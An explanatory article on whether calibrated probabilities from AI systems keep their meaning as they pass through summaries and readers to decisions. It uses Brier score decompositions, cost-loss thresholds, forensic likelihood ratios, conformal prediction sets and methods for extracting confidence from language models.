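# Calibrated probabilities from AI systems to human decision-makers: does uncertainty survive the handoff?

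## What is a calibrated likelihood, and how can one tell whether it survived?

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services forecast rain this way, and statistical models do the same for a patient's recovery, a loan default or a defendant's reoffending. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also attach a probability to an answer or to a claim about the world. Forecasts are *calibrated* if, over many cases, their probabilities match how often the events happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard illustration: of all the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% happen.

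Decision-makers seldom read such a number straight from the model. A chatbot turns it into a sentence, another program may condense the sentence into a briefing, and a busy reader takes away an impression. Researchers can test whether the 30% is still 30% after these steps, and weather forecasters developed most of the tools for doing so long before language models existed.

The tools need many forecasts, because a single one proves almost nothing. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, Fischhoff (2012) describes an October 2005 survey in which he and his colleagues asked public health experts and technology experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put the chance near 10%, and the technology experts put it higher. No pandemic came. That would surprise an expert who had said 70%, but it would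 not refute the forecast, because a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. A set of events can show whether forecasts are calibrated. Fischhoff reports that the foreign policy experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident, while it rains about 70% of the time when American weather forecasters announce a 70% chance.

### Sorting cases and labelling them

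Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration does not even require knowledge of the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure can generate calibrated forecasts whatever the weather turns out to be.

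The forecaster who always says 50% is stating the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the event. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the base rate is always a calibrated forecast. Few people would call it informative, though. If a quarter of a hospital's patients return within a month, a system that prints 25% beside every name is perfectly calibrated. The hospital's managers could use the figure to plan beds, if they didn't already know it, but it wouldn't help a nurse with time to telephone ten patients decide which ten to call.

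Foster and Hart divide forecasting into sorting, which puts similar cases into the same bin, and labelling, which gives each bin a number. Calibration depends only on the labels. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has sorted the days perfectly but labelled them wrongly, and anyone with a record of past forecasts can correct this by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but no such correction can make the forecasts more informative, because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always enforce calibration afterwards but cannot improve how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes.

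Statisticians call the quality of the sorting *discrimination*. Its most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For language models, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, so a model that inflated every confidence by the same amount would keep the same AUROC while its calibration got worse.

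### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* shows calibration by plotting how often the event followed each stated probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the forecaster overstated the chance. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) presents the same comparison as a table for 85 forecasts of rain. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, 29% of those from 40% to 59%, and only half of those at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, but the highest probabilities were too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

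Research on AI usually compresses the diagram into one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with a weight for the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

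Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share that were correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence; a perfect score is zero.

The calibration error is not fully reliable. It depends on the bins, and language models make this worse by repeating a few values such as 95 and 100. When *Rescaling confidence* (2026) varied the number of bins for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice benchmark, the error shifted by up to about 13% of its value between ten bins and twenty. Better estimators cannot fully solve this. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that, for the squared version of the error, no estimator can be consistent on finite data without further assumptions. A more serious problem for judging whether information survived is that the error can be low when there is no information, as with the base-rate forecaster. *Fact-Checking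 with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that where accuracy is high, a model that gives every answer the same high confidence can have a deceptively low error.

### The Brier score and its parts

The *Brier score* takes in calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $y_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

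$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. (Brier's original formula added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his published scores are twice today's.)

A forecaster cannot improve the expected score by shading the truth. Suppose the real chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $x$. The expected score is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=p(1-p)+(x-p)^2,$$

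and the last term disappears only when $x=p$. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. The term $p(1-p)$ stays whatever the forecaster does. A perfectly honest 50% still costs 0.25 on average.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes the split as follows, for forecasts that take the values $P_1,\dots,P_K$, where $n_k$ counts the uses of value $P_k$, $\bar o_k$ is the frequency of the event on those occasions and $\bar o$ is the base rate:

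$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The names are slightly misleading. *Reliability* is a penalty for stating probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. *Resolution* is a credit for separating more likely events from less likely ones, and it is zero for anyone who states the base rate every time. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events. Siegert shows that each part is also a difference between Brier scores on the same events. Replacing every stated probability with the frequency that followed it lowers the score by exactly the reliability term. The resolution is how much lower these corrected forecasts score than the base rate does, and the uncertainty is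 the base rate's own score.

Forecasts with similar Brier scores can have different faults. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from four institutions. The US forecasts did best, with a Brier score of 0.144. The Korean forecasts and those from Trinity College Dublin had similar scores, 0.184 and 0.193. The Korean forecasts had the poorest discrimination of the four, while the Dublin forecasts overstated the chance of a flare, which a user could correct.

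The uncertainty term also means that Brier scores can be compared fairly only when they come from the same set of events. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 in several languages and found that its calibration error was worst in Chinese, at about 0.42, yet its Chinese Brier score, about 0.196, was nearly its best outside English. The model's Chinese answers were mostly wrong and its confidence was uniformly low, and the uncertainty term is small when nearly all answers are wrong.

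Anyone who wants calibration figures for a current language model will usually have to compute them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Doubt about a likelihood

Two identical probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose doctors have seen 3 relapses among 10 patients on a new drug and 300 among 1,000 patients on an old one. They would put the next patient's chance of relapse near 30% on either drug. Then ten more patients take each drug, and six in each group relapse. The estimate for the new drug rises to 45%, while the estimate for the old one stays near 30%. The new drug's estimate was less certain from the start, and that uncertainty bears on whether to decide now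 or wait for more evidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a related distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the question and which further study cannot remove, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. They add that standard calibration measures treat the two alike.

Fischhoff's advice suggests a way to check whether uncertainty about a likelihood is calibrated when there are many such estimates. An analyst can ask experts for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and count how often the truth falls outside. If more than one range in ten misses, the experts are overconfident. In a comment below a 2024 post by Jessica Hullman on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Daniel Lakeland argued that this kind of uncertainty cannot be calibrated. In his example, a model gives a 90% chance that between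 40% and 50% of the photons from a distant galaxy will land in a certain part of a detector. He is right about a single galaxy. Future photons can confirm or contradict the 40% to 50%, which is a frequency, but the 90% expresses how much credence the evidence supports, and Lakeland held that nobody could observe that even in principle.

Some institutions use different words for a likelihood and for uncertainty about that likelihood. Fischhoff reprints the key to a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, in which "probably" and "likely" mean a better than even chance, while "may be" and "suggest" mark cases where the analysts could not assess the likelihood. An editor who replaces "may be" with "unlikely" therefore adds a forecast the analysts did not make, and a Brier score cannot detect the change because the analysts gave no probability to score.

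### Five handoffs

A likelihood can change whenever it passes from one model, document or person to the next. There are up to five of these *handoffs* between an AI system and a decision.

1. *Model to text.* A language model computes probabilities internally, but users and other programs see only the words it writes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the internal probabilities can be well calibrated while the stated confidence is not, or the reverse.
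2. *Text to summary.* A model or an editor shortens the text and may drop a number or a hedge on the way.
3. *Agent to agent.* An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, passes its result to another agent, which builds on it.
4. *Text to reader.* A person turns the words back into a belief. Fischhoff retells how the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951, a phrase they had all approved. The answers ran from 1:4 to 4:1.
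5. *Reader to action.* The person decides, and may ignore a probability that they understood perfectly well.

To find out what survived, one scores the probabilities for the same events at each stage. The first score uses the model's own probabilities, the next uses the probabilities a reader would take from the summary, and so on. At the last stage an action replaces the probability, so the score also accounts for the action's consequences.

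### Two hundred cases, scored stage by stage

For example, a model might estimate the chance that each of 200 patients leaving hospital will return within a month. It gives 100 of them a 10% chance and the other 100 a 40% chance. If 10 patients return from the first group and 40 from the second, the model is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.09 in the first group (0.1 × 0.9) and 0.24 in the second (0.4 × 0.6), which averages to 0.165. A forecaster who knew only the base rate of 25% (50 of 200 patients) would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

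Two editors summarise the results. One writes that a return is "possible" for every patient, which the reader takes to mean 25%. The other writes "no concern" for the first group and "likely" for the second, which the reader takes to mean 0% and 70%.

| What reaches the reader | Read as | Brier score | Reliability (penalty) | Resolution (credit) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's numbers | 10% and 40% | 0.165 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.70 |
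| "Possible" for all | 25% and 25% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "No concern" and "likely" | 0% and 70% | 0.215 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A reader who sees "possible" has the same information as someone who knows only the base rate. Everything the model had learned about individual patients is lost, but the expected calibration error is still zero, so it does not reveal the loss.

The reader who is told "no concern" or "likely" scores worse than the base rate would. Ten patients labeled "no concern" come back, each adding the maximum penalty of 1, and 60 of the 100 labeled "likely" do not. But the labels still separate lower-risk patients from higher-risk ones. If the reader keeps a record and learns that this editor's "no concern" means 10% and "likely" means 40%, the score drops back to 0.165. Keeping a record would not do the same for the reader of "possible". Which summary did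 more harm therefore depends on whether anyone will check it against outcomes.

The score also depends on how readers interpret the words. If "no concern" means 0% to the reader, the summary scores better than the base rate when "likely" means less than about 59% in the second group, and worse when it means more. A researcher therefore has to ask readers what number they take from a phrase before scoring it. If the editor had written a flat "no" and "yes", read as 0% and 100%, the score would have been 0.35. Murphy criticized this practice in a 1993 passage quoted in Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, writing that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

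*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) measures how much worse real forecasts score when a user receives only categories, such as "between 20% and 40%", instead of exact probabilities. The data were 4,928 cases of unusually warm or cool water in the equatorial Pacific. The exact probabilities had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50% (lower is better). Grouping the probabilities into a small number of categories made the score up to 25% worse.

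Bröcker proves that a forecast derived only from another forecast can never have more resolution than the original, even if the derivation is partly random. Rewrites that add no new facts therefore can't improve the sorting. They can still improve the total score, because if the model was overconfident, a cautious editor may move the labels closer to the truth. This is a good reason to look at the parts of the score as well as the total.

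Readers, though, often have information of their own. Hullman argues that calibration is enough to justify taking a prediction at face value only when the decision-maker has no other relevant information, and that people usually keep a doctor in the loop because the doctor may notice something the model could not. A good score for the doctor's final judgments can therefore come from the doctor's own knowledge and be little evidence that the model's uncertainty survived the handoff. Siegert cautions that the base rate is often too easy a benchmark, and that a better one is the forecast people would use if they had no other. In his example of European summer temperature forecasts, using a prediction from the previous summer as the benchmark instead of the long-run average cut the apparent resolution by almost half. For the doctor, the equivalent benchmark is an unaided judgment of the same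 patients.

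## What can a decision-maker do with a probability that a summary does not allow?

A decision-maker can use a probability to judge whether acting is worthwhile. For example, a hospital loses little by phoning a discharged patient who would have stayed well anyway, but much more when a patient it didn't phone comes back as an emergency. Anyone who knows the size of both losses can work out how likely a return must be to justify a call, then compare that threshold with the patient's probability. If the summary contains only a word like "possible" or "likely", they have to supply the number themselves.

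Weather forecasters have used the simplest version of this calculation, the *cost-loss model*, since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who will lose an amount $L$ if an event happens, unless the user has already paid a smaller amount $C$ for protection. Acting costs $C$ whatever happens. If the event has probability $p$, not acting costs $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

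$$pL>C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

A user should act when the probability of a loss exceeds $C/L$, the cost of preventing the loss divided by its size. Someone who can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 should act at any probability above 10%, even though most of the losses they guard against would not have happened.

A user who knows only the base rate can either protect every time or never protect. The cheaper option is the benchmark a forecast has to beat. At the other extreme, a user with perfect foresight would pay $C$ only when the event was going to happen.

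### Two hundred patients and three ways to prevent a return

In the earlier example, 200 patients leave hospital. Of the 100 with a 10% chance of returning, 10 return, and of the 100 with a 40% chance, 40 return. Suppose that each return costs the hospital 100, and that the hospital can prevent it with a phone call (5), a home visit (20) or a week of home nursing (50). If home visits always worked, they would be worth making for patients whose chance of returning was above 20%. No real programme works every time, so the actual threshold is higher. If home visits prevented half of the returns, it would be 40%.

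A hospital that offers home visits has a threshold of 20%. It spends 2,000 on visits to the 40% group and 1,000 on the ten returns from the other group, for a total of 3,000. If it had known only the base rate of 25%, it would have visited everyone for 4,000. A hospital that offers home nursing has a threshold of 50%, which neither group reaches, so its best option is to do nothing and pay 5,000 for the 50 returns.

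Suppose the hospitals receive an alarm instead of the probabilities, and it sounds for every patient in the 40% group. The home visits continue as before. But if the other hospital buys home nursing whenever the alarm sounds, it pays 5,000 for nursing and 1,000 for the ten returns among the remaining patients. This total of 6,000 is more than it would have paid if it had ignored the forecast. Resetting the alarm to sound for everyone would suit a hospital that uses phone calls but make the other two worse off.

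The two editors' summaries from the earlier example have similar effects. The table shows what each hospital spends if it reads "possible" as 25%, "no concern" as 0% and "likely" as 70%.

| Prevention and its cost | Threshold | The model's numbers | "Possible" for all | "No concern" and "likely" | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call (5) | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 250 |
| Home visit (20) | 20% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
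| Home nursing (50) | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2,500 |

"No concern" and "likely" had the worst Brier score of the three summaries, but they work as well as the model's own numbers for deciding on home visits, because the threshold for a visit doesn't separate 0% from 10% or 40% from 70%. For phone calls and home nursing, they are worse than "possible". An editor would therefore need to know the reader's threshold to choose a summary, and the readers of a briefing can have many different thresholds. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* similarly notes that probabilities let people choose how likely an event must be before they act, which a single yes/no forecast does not.

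In Richardson's study of five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the winter of 2001–02, probabilities were worth more to every user than a single yes/no forecast, and they helped a much wider range of users. The yes/no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 about 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have given them, and it gave users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 nothing. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) reports the same pattern for European rain in the summer of 2014. The comparison slightly favors the probabilities, because they came from an ensemble of many model runs and the yes/no forecast came from one. Palmer and Richardson note that attaching a spread of past errors to the single forecast makes it more valuable, though still less so than the ensemble.

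The cost-loss model also gives the Brier score a practical meaning. If users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of the possible savings that a forecast brings them as a group equals the fraction by which its Brier score improves on the base rate's. In the hospital example, both are 12%. Real users' ratios are not spread evenly. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If these are typical, most of the savings depend on distinguishing between low probabilities, such as 2% and 10%, and a phrase like "no concern" hides the difference.

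The model minimises only the average expense, but a user whom one bad year could ruin will also care about the spread of losses. Stephenson (2025) derives the variance of the total loss for such users. The model also describes what people should do, which may differ from what they do. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate, the chance that anyone acts on a warning at all.

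### A probability or a likelihood ratio?

Comparing the model's probability with a threshold works if the decision-maker's cases resemble those on which the model was calibrated. Suppose an AI system reads scans at a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have a certain disease, and it reports an 80% chance of disease for one scan. A family doctor gets the same report for a similar scan, but only 1% of her patients have the disease. For her patient, 80% is too high, even if the system is perfectly calibrated at the clinic.

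She can correct it with Bayes' rule, which Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, write in terms of odds:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The *prior odds* describe the chance that a claim is true before the evidence, and the *posterior odds* describe it after. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. At the clinic, the scan moved the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, so the likelihood ratio is 36. The family doctor starts at 1:99, and multiplying by 36 gives odds of 36:99, or a probability of about 27%. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, the clinic should treat this patient and the family doctor should not, although they have the same scan.

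The correction assumes that sick people produce the same kinds of scan in both places, and that healthy people do too. If the family doctor sees the disease earlier, when it shows less clearly, the ratio for her patients will differ from 36.

Either a posterior probability or a likelihood ratio can be the right number to report. The posterior is ready to use, but only at one base rate. Readers can use the likelihood ratio at other base rates, but they have to supply the base rate and do the multiplication. A report that gives the 80% together with the 10% base rate serves both kinds of reader, because they can calculate the likelihood ratio of 36 from those two figures, which they can't do if a summary omits the base rate.

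Another problem with moving the ratio to a new reader is that the reader may have counted the evidence already. Suppose a doctor at the clinic has studied the scan herself and gone from 10% to 80%. If she then multiplies her odds of 4:1 by the AI system's ratio of 36, she gets 144:1, or more than 99%. She has counted the scan twice, and if the AI system saw nothing in it that she missed, she should have stayed at 80%. If the ratio of 36 had come from a blood test whose errors were independent of the scan's, 99% would have been correct. Most cases lie somewhere in between. In Lund and Iyer's formula, every probability is conditional on what the decision-maker already knows, so the proper ratio is the one for evidence that is new to her. An AI system can't compute that ratio without knowing what she has seen, but it can at least list the evidence behind its number.

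### The court's odds and the expert's ratio

Forensic scientists have argued for decades about which number an expert should report. A scientist can say how much more probable a DNA match is if the defendant left the sample than if someone else did. To say how probable it is that the defendant left it, the scientist would also have to weigh the alibi and the witness testimony, which is the court's job. Training slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe the expert's task as assessing the value of the findings without giving an opinion on the competing claims.

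The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan for nearly sixty European laboratories to report in this way, as the institute has done since 2010. The guideline, from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), bases evaluation in every forensic discipline on the likelihood ratio (ENFSI, 2024). The Dutch examiners usually put the result into words, such as "much more probable", but Lund and Iyer point out that a court cannot multiply its prior odds by a phrase.

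Their main objection is that Bayes' rule applies to a person's own likelihood ratio and does not justify substituting somebody else's. The ratio depends on which alternatives a person considers and how much weight they give each one. Suppose a partial DNA profile would certainly match if the defendant were the source, would match a random stranger once in 1,000 times, and would match the defendant's brother once in ten. Against a stranger, the ratio is 1,000. A juror who thinks that, if the defendant is innocent, there is a 20% chance his brother did it and an 80% chance a stranger did should use 1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001), or about 48. The expert can't calculate that ratio without knowing how strongly the juror suspects the brother.

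Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to report how much the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions. They propose arranging the assumptions from strict to loose and computing the range of ratios at each level, a scheme they call an uncertainty pyramid.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call this a straw man. They write that nobody has ever asked jurors to adopt the expert's ratio as their own. The expert states it, explains the assumptions and faces cross-examination, and the jury then accepts, rejects or adjusts it. They also deny that there is a "true value" from which the expert's ratio could deviate, because a ratio describes somebody's state of knowledge. They agree that testing the assumptions is good practice, but say experts already do it.

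The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests, because both leave the final ratio to the court. But the reply depends heavily on the courtroom, where a juror can hear a lawyer ask about the brother. Someone reading an AI system's number in a briefing usually has no expert to question, which makes Lund and Iyer's request for a range hard to dismiss in that setting.

A range matters most when it crosses the threshold. Suppose the ratio for the scan is between 12 and 108. At the specialist clinic, the probability of disease is then between 57% and 92%, so a doctor with a threshold of 50% treats the patient either way. At the family practice, it is between 11% and 52%, so a further test might change the decision. If no further test is possible and the doctor cares only about the average outcome, she still has to choose one probability within the range and act on it.

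### Handing over a set of possibilities

Some AI systems give a list of candidate answers instead of a probability. In *conformal prediction*, the list comes with a guarantee that it will contain the true answer in, say, 90% of cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual procedure and compares what people can do with these lists and with calibrated probabilities.

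The procedure needs a model that scores each possible answer and a set of past cases with known answers. For example, the model could diagnose skin conditions, and the cases could be 99 past patients.

1. For each past patient, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high value means that the truth surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
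3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose value is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order in which the patients arrived carries no information, the new value is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of a rank of 90 or below, which puts the true diagnosis on the list. The argument works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, which makes the method attractive. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate a full set of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of possible answers.

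The guarantee holds only on average across all patients. If the lists contain the truth for 95% of 900 patients with light skin and for 45% of 100 patients with dark skin, overall coverage is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that wrongly describe the guarantee as "personalized" or "individualized".

Nor does a set say which of its members is more likely. Suppose the list for a patient reads "eczema or melanoma", a biopsy costs 20 and a missed melanoma costs 100, so that the threshold for a biopsy is 20%. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which a person might use such a list:

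- A reader who splits the probability equally puts melanoma at 50% and orders the biopsy.
- A reader who knows that 20% of the clinic's patients have eczema and 2% have melanoma might share out the promised 90% in that proportion. Melanoma then gets about 8%, and there is no biopsy.
- A cautious reader looks only at the worst outcome on the list, compares a loss of 20 with a loss of 100, and orders the biopsy however unlikely melanoma is.

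Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that the cautious rule is best for a person who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst case. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is correct for a person who wants the best result on average. With a calibrated probability, that person does have a correct procedure, which is to compare the probability with 20%. The set can also omit a diagnosis that matters. If the cut-off is 15%, the list leaves out melanoma at 14%, and a doctor who would order a biopsy at 5% doesn't learn of the risk.

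In theory, then, a decision-maker is better off with a calibrated probability whenever one is available. Hullman and colleagues still see a use for sets, because people may not use probabilities as the theory prescribes, and a short list can direct a busy doctor's attention to conditions she would not have considered.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

The case for probabilities has assumed a reader who knows only the forecast and can therefore take a calibrated number at face value. Small departures from calibration do such a reader limited harm. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the expected calibration error caps what a person can lose by trusting the stated probabilities. For "no concern" and "likely" the error was 0.20, so with $L=100$ no hospital can lose more than 20 per patient. The hospital that loses the most, where prevention costs just under 70, loses about 15.

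The experts whom organisations keep in the process may know more than the probability reflects. Jessica Hullman adds that they must also answer for individual decisions, while calibration is a property of many cases. Two calibrated models can give the same patient quite different probabilities.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that private knowledge can make a perfectly calibrated probability misleading. They assume that a sensible person follows a *monotone* rule, which treats higher confidence as a reason to act. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when she and the AI system are both 70% confident would also treat when both are 80% confident. Their theorem is that in infinitely many situations, every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI system is perfectly calibrated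 and the doctor's own confidence rises with the true risk.

For example, suppose the doctor knows which of the 200 patients have relatives who have moved in to help, but the model's data doesn't include this. She sorts the patients into those she worries about and those she doesn't, and the 50 returns are split between the two groups as follows.

| | AI system: 10% | AI system: 40% |
|---|---|---|
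| Doctor not worried | 4 of 50 return (8%) | 1 of 50 returns (2%) |
| Doctor worried | 6 of 50 return (12%) | 39 of 50 return (78%) |

The AI system is still calibrated, since 10 of the 100 patients it gave a 10% probability return, as do 40 of the 100 it gave 40%. The doctor's judgment is also good, since 5% of the patients she isn't worried about return, compared with 45% of those she is worried about. But among the patients she isn't worried about, those with the higher AI probability are less likely to return, because they are frail people whose families have moved in.

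If phone calls cost 5 each and the threshold is 5%, the hospital should call everyone except these 50 people. That costs 750 for the calls and 100 for the one return, or 850 in all. No monotone rule allows this, because if the hospital calls patients who don't worry the doctor when their probability is 10%, it must also call them when it is 40%. The best monotone rules, calling everybody or calling only the patients who worry the doctor, cost 1,000 each. The AI system's probability and the doctor's knowledge together contain enough information to save another 150, but a sensible person would not find the rule that saves it.

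Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property *alignment*. Confidence is perfectly aligned if the true chance never falls when the person's confidence and the AI system's both rise or stay the same. Under perfect alignment, some monotone rule is optimal, and if alignment fails slightly, the loss is at most proportional to the failure. They show that alignment can be achieved by having the person state her confidence first and then calibrating the AI system separately for each level of that confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the display for patients who don't worry the doctor would read 8% or 2% instead of 10% or 40%. Comparing those figures with 5% leads her to the 850. This requires somebody to record the doctor's judgment before she sees the AI system's, and to collect enough outcomes at every level.

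It is less clear how often real tasks look like this. In existing data on four tasks, people who saw the AI system's confidence did better than the AI system alone only on the task with the best alignment. The two researchers warn that comparing different tasks is weak evidence. In a later paper, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), they reported a card-game experiment in which people made better decisions when alignment was closer.

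A doctor might also discover the odd pattern through experience, once enough frail patients with attentive families had stayed well. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how much a person loses while learning this way. Without alignment, she has to learn separately what to do for each combination of her own confidence and the AI system's, and in the worst case her total loss grows with the number of combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs only one cut-off on the AI system's confidence for each level of her own, so the loss no longer grows with the number of values the AI system can display.

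### Uncertainty without a number

A more basic objection is that much of what professionals are unsure about has no probability. *Beyond Quantification* (Flynn, 2025) summarises an argument by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues, who distinguish missing knowledge from "hermeneutic uncertainty", where a situation allows several legitimate interpretations. A doctor may suspect that a patient suffers abuse at home and wonder whether asking about it would put her in danger. A teacher may be unable to tell whether a pupil has misunderstood a text or interpreted it from another cultural perspective. On this view, a percentage makes such cases seem clearer than they are and pushes aside the judgment they require. Delacroix and colleagues want doctors, teachers and lawyers to decide together how AI systems in their fields should express doubt. In the case of suspected abuse, Flynn suggests that the AI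 could prompt the doctor to consider the patient's social context and ask open questions.

The cost-loss model offers a partial answer because it separates facts from values. The probability describes what may happen, and everything people care about goes into the threshold for acting. Palmer and Richardson stress that the loss can include human suffering. People don't have to put a price on it, because their choices reveal a threshold. At an event where Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) asked participants about weather decisions, people generally chose to leave a campsite at lower probabilities than they chose to go to the beach. ECMWF treats such thresholds as "cost/loss ratios of feelings". Gittelson and colleagues say that even a purely qualitative opinion on forensic evidence should rest on the two questions behind a likelihood ratio, which are how probable the evidence is if the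 claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false.

This answer works for the doctor. Whether the patient is being abused and whether asking her about it would endanger her are both questions of fact, even if nobody can estimate either probability well. The threshold depends on how much danger is worth risking, and an AI system that gave only a probability of abuse would leave that decision to the doctor. The answer works less well for the teacher. If two readings of the essay are both legitimate, no later event will show which was right, so there is nothing to calibrate a probability against. An AI system would help the teacher more by setting out both readings.

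## How well do language models know how likely they are to be right?

To compare a language model's probability with a threshold, a decision-maker first needs a way to get that probability from the model. A system that scores hospital patients outputs one every time, but a chatbot writes sentences, so researchers have found several ways to extract a confidence from it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides them into methods that use only the model's text and methods that need its internal numbers. Two methods can give very different confidences for the same answer.

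### Five ways to get a confidence

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or a piece of one, and it computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This takes no extra computation, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which some companies don't release. It also works poorly for free text, because the probability of a single answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A model that reasons at length before answering has usually already written that B is correct by the time it writes "B" as its answer, so the probability of "B" is close to 1 even if the reasoning was poor.

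In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the wording problem by showing a model its own proposed answer and asking whether it was true. The confidence is then the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This takes one more short query and still requires token probabilities. The model checks the answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so if it learned a wrong date from its training text, it may also judge that date to be true.

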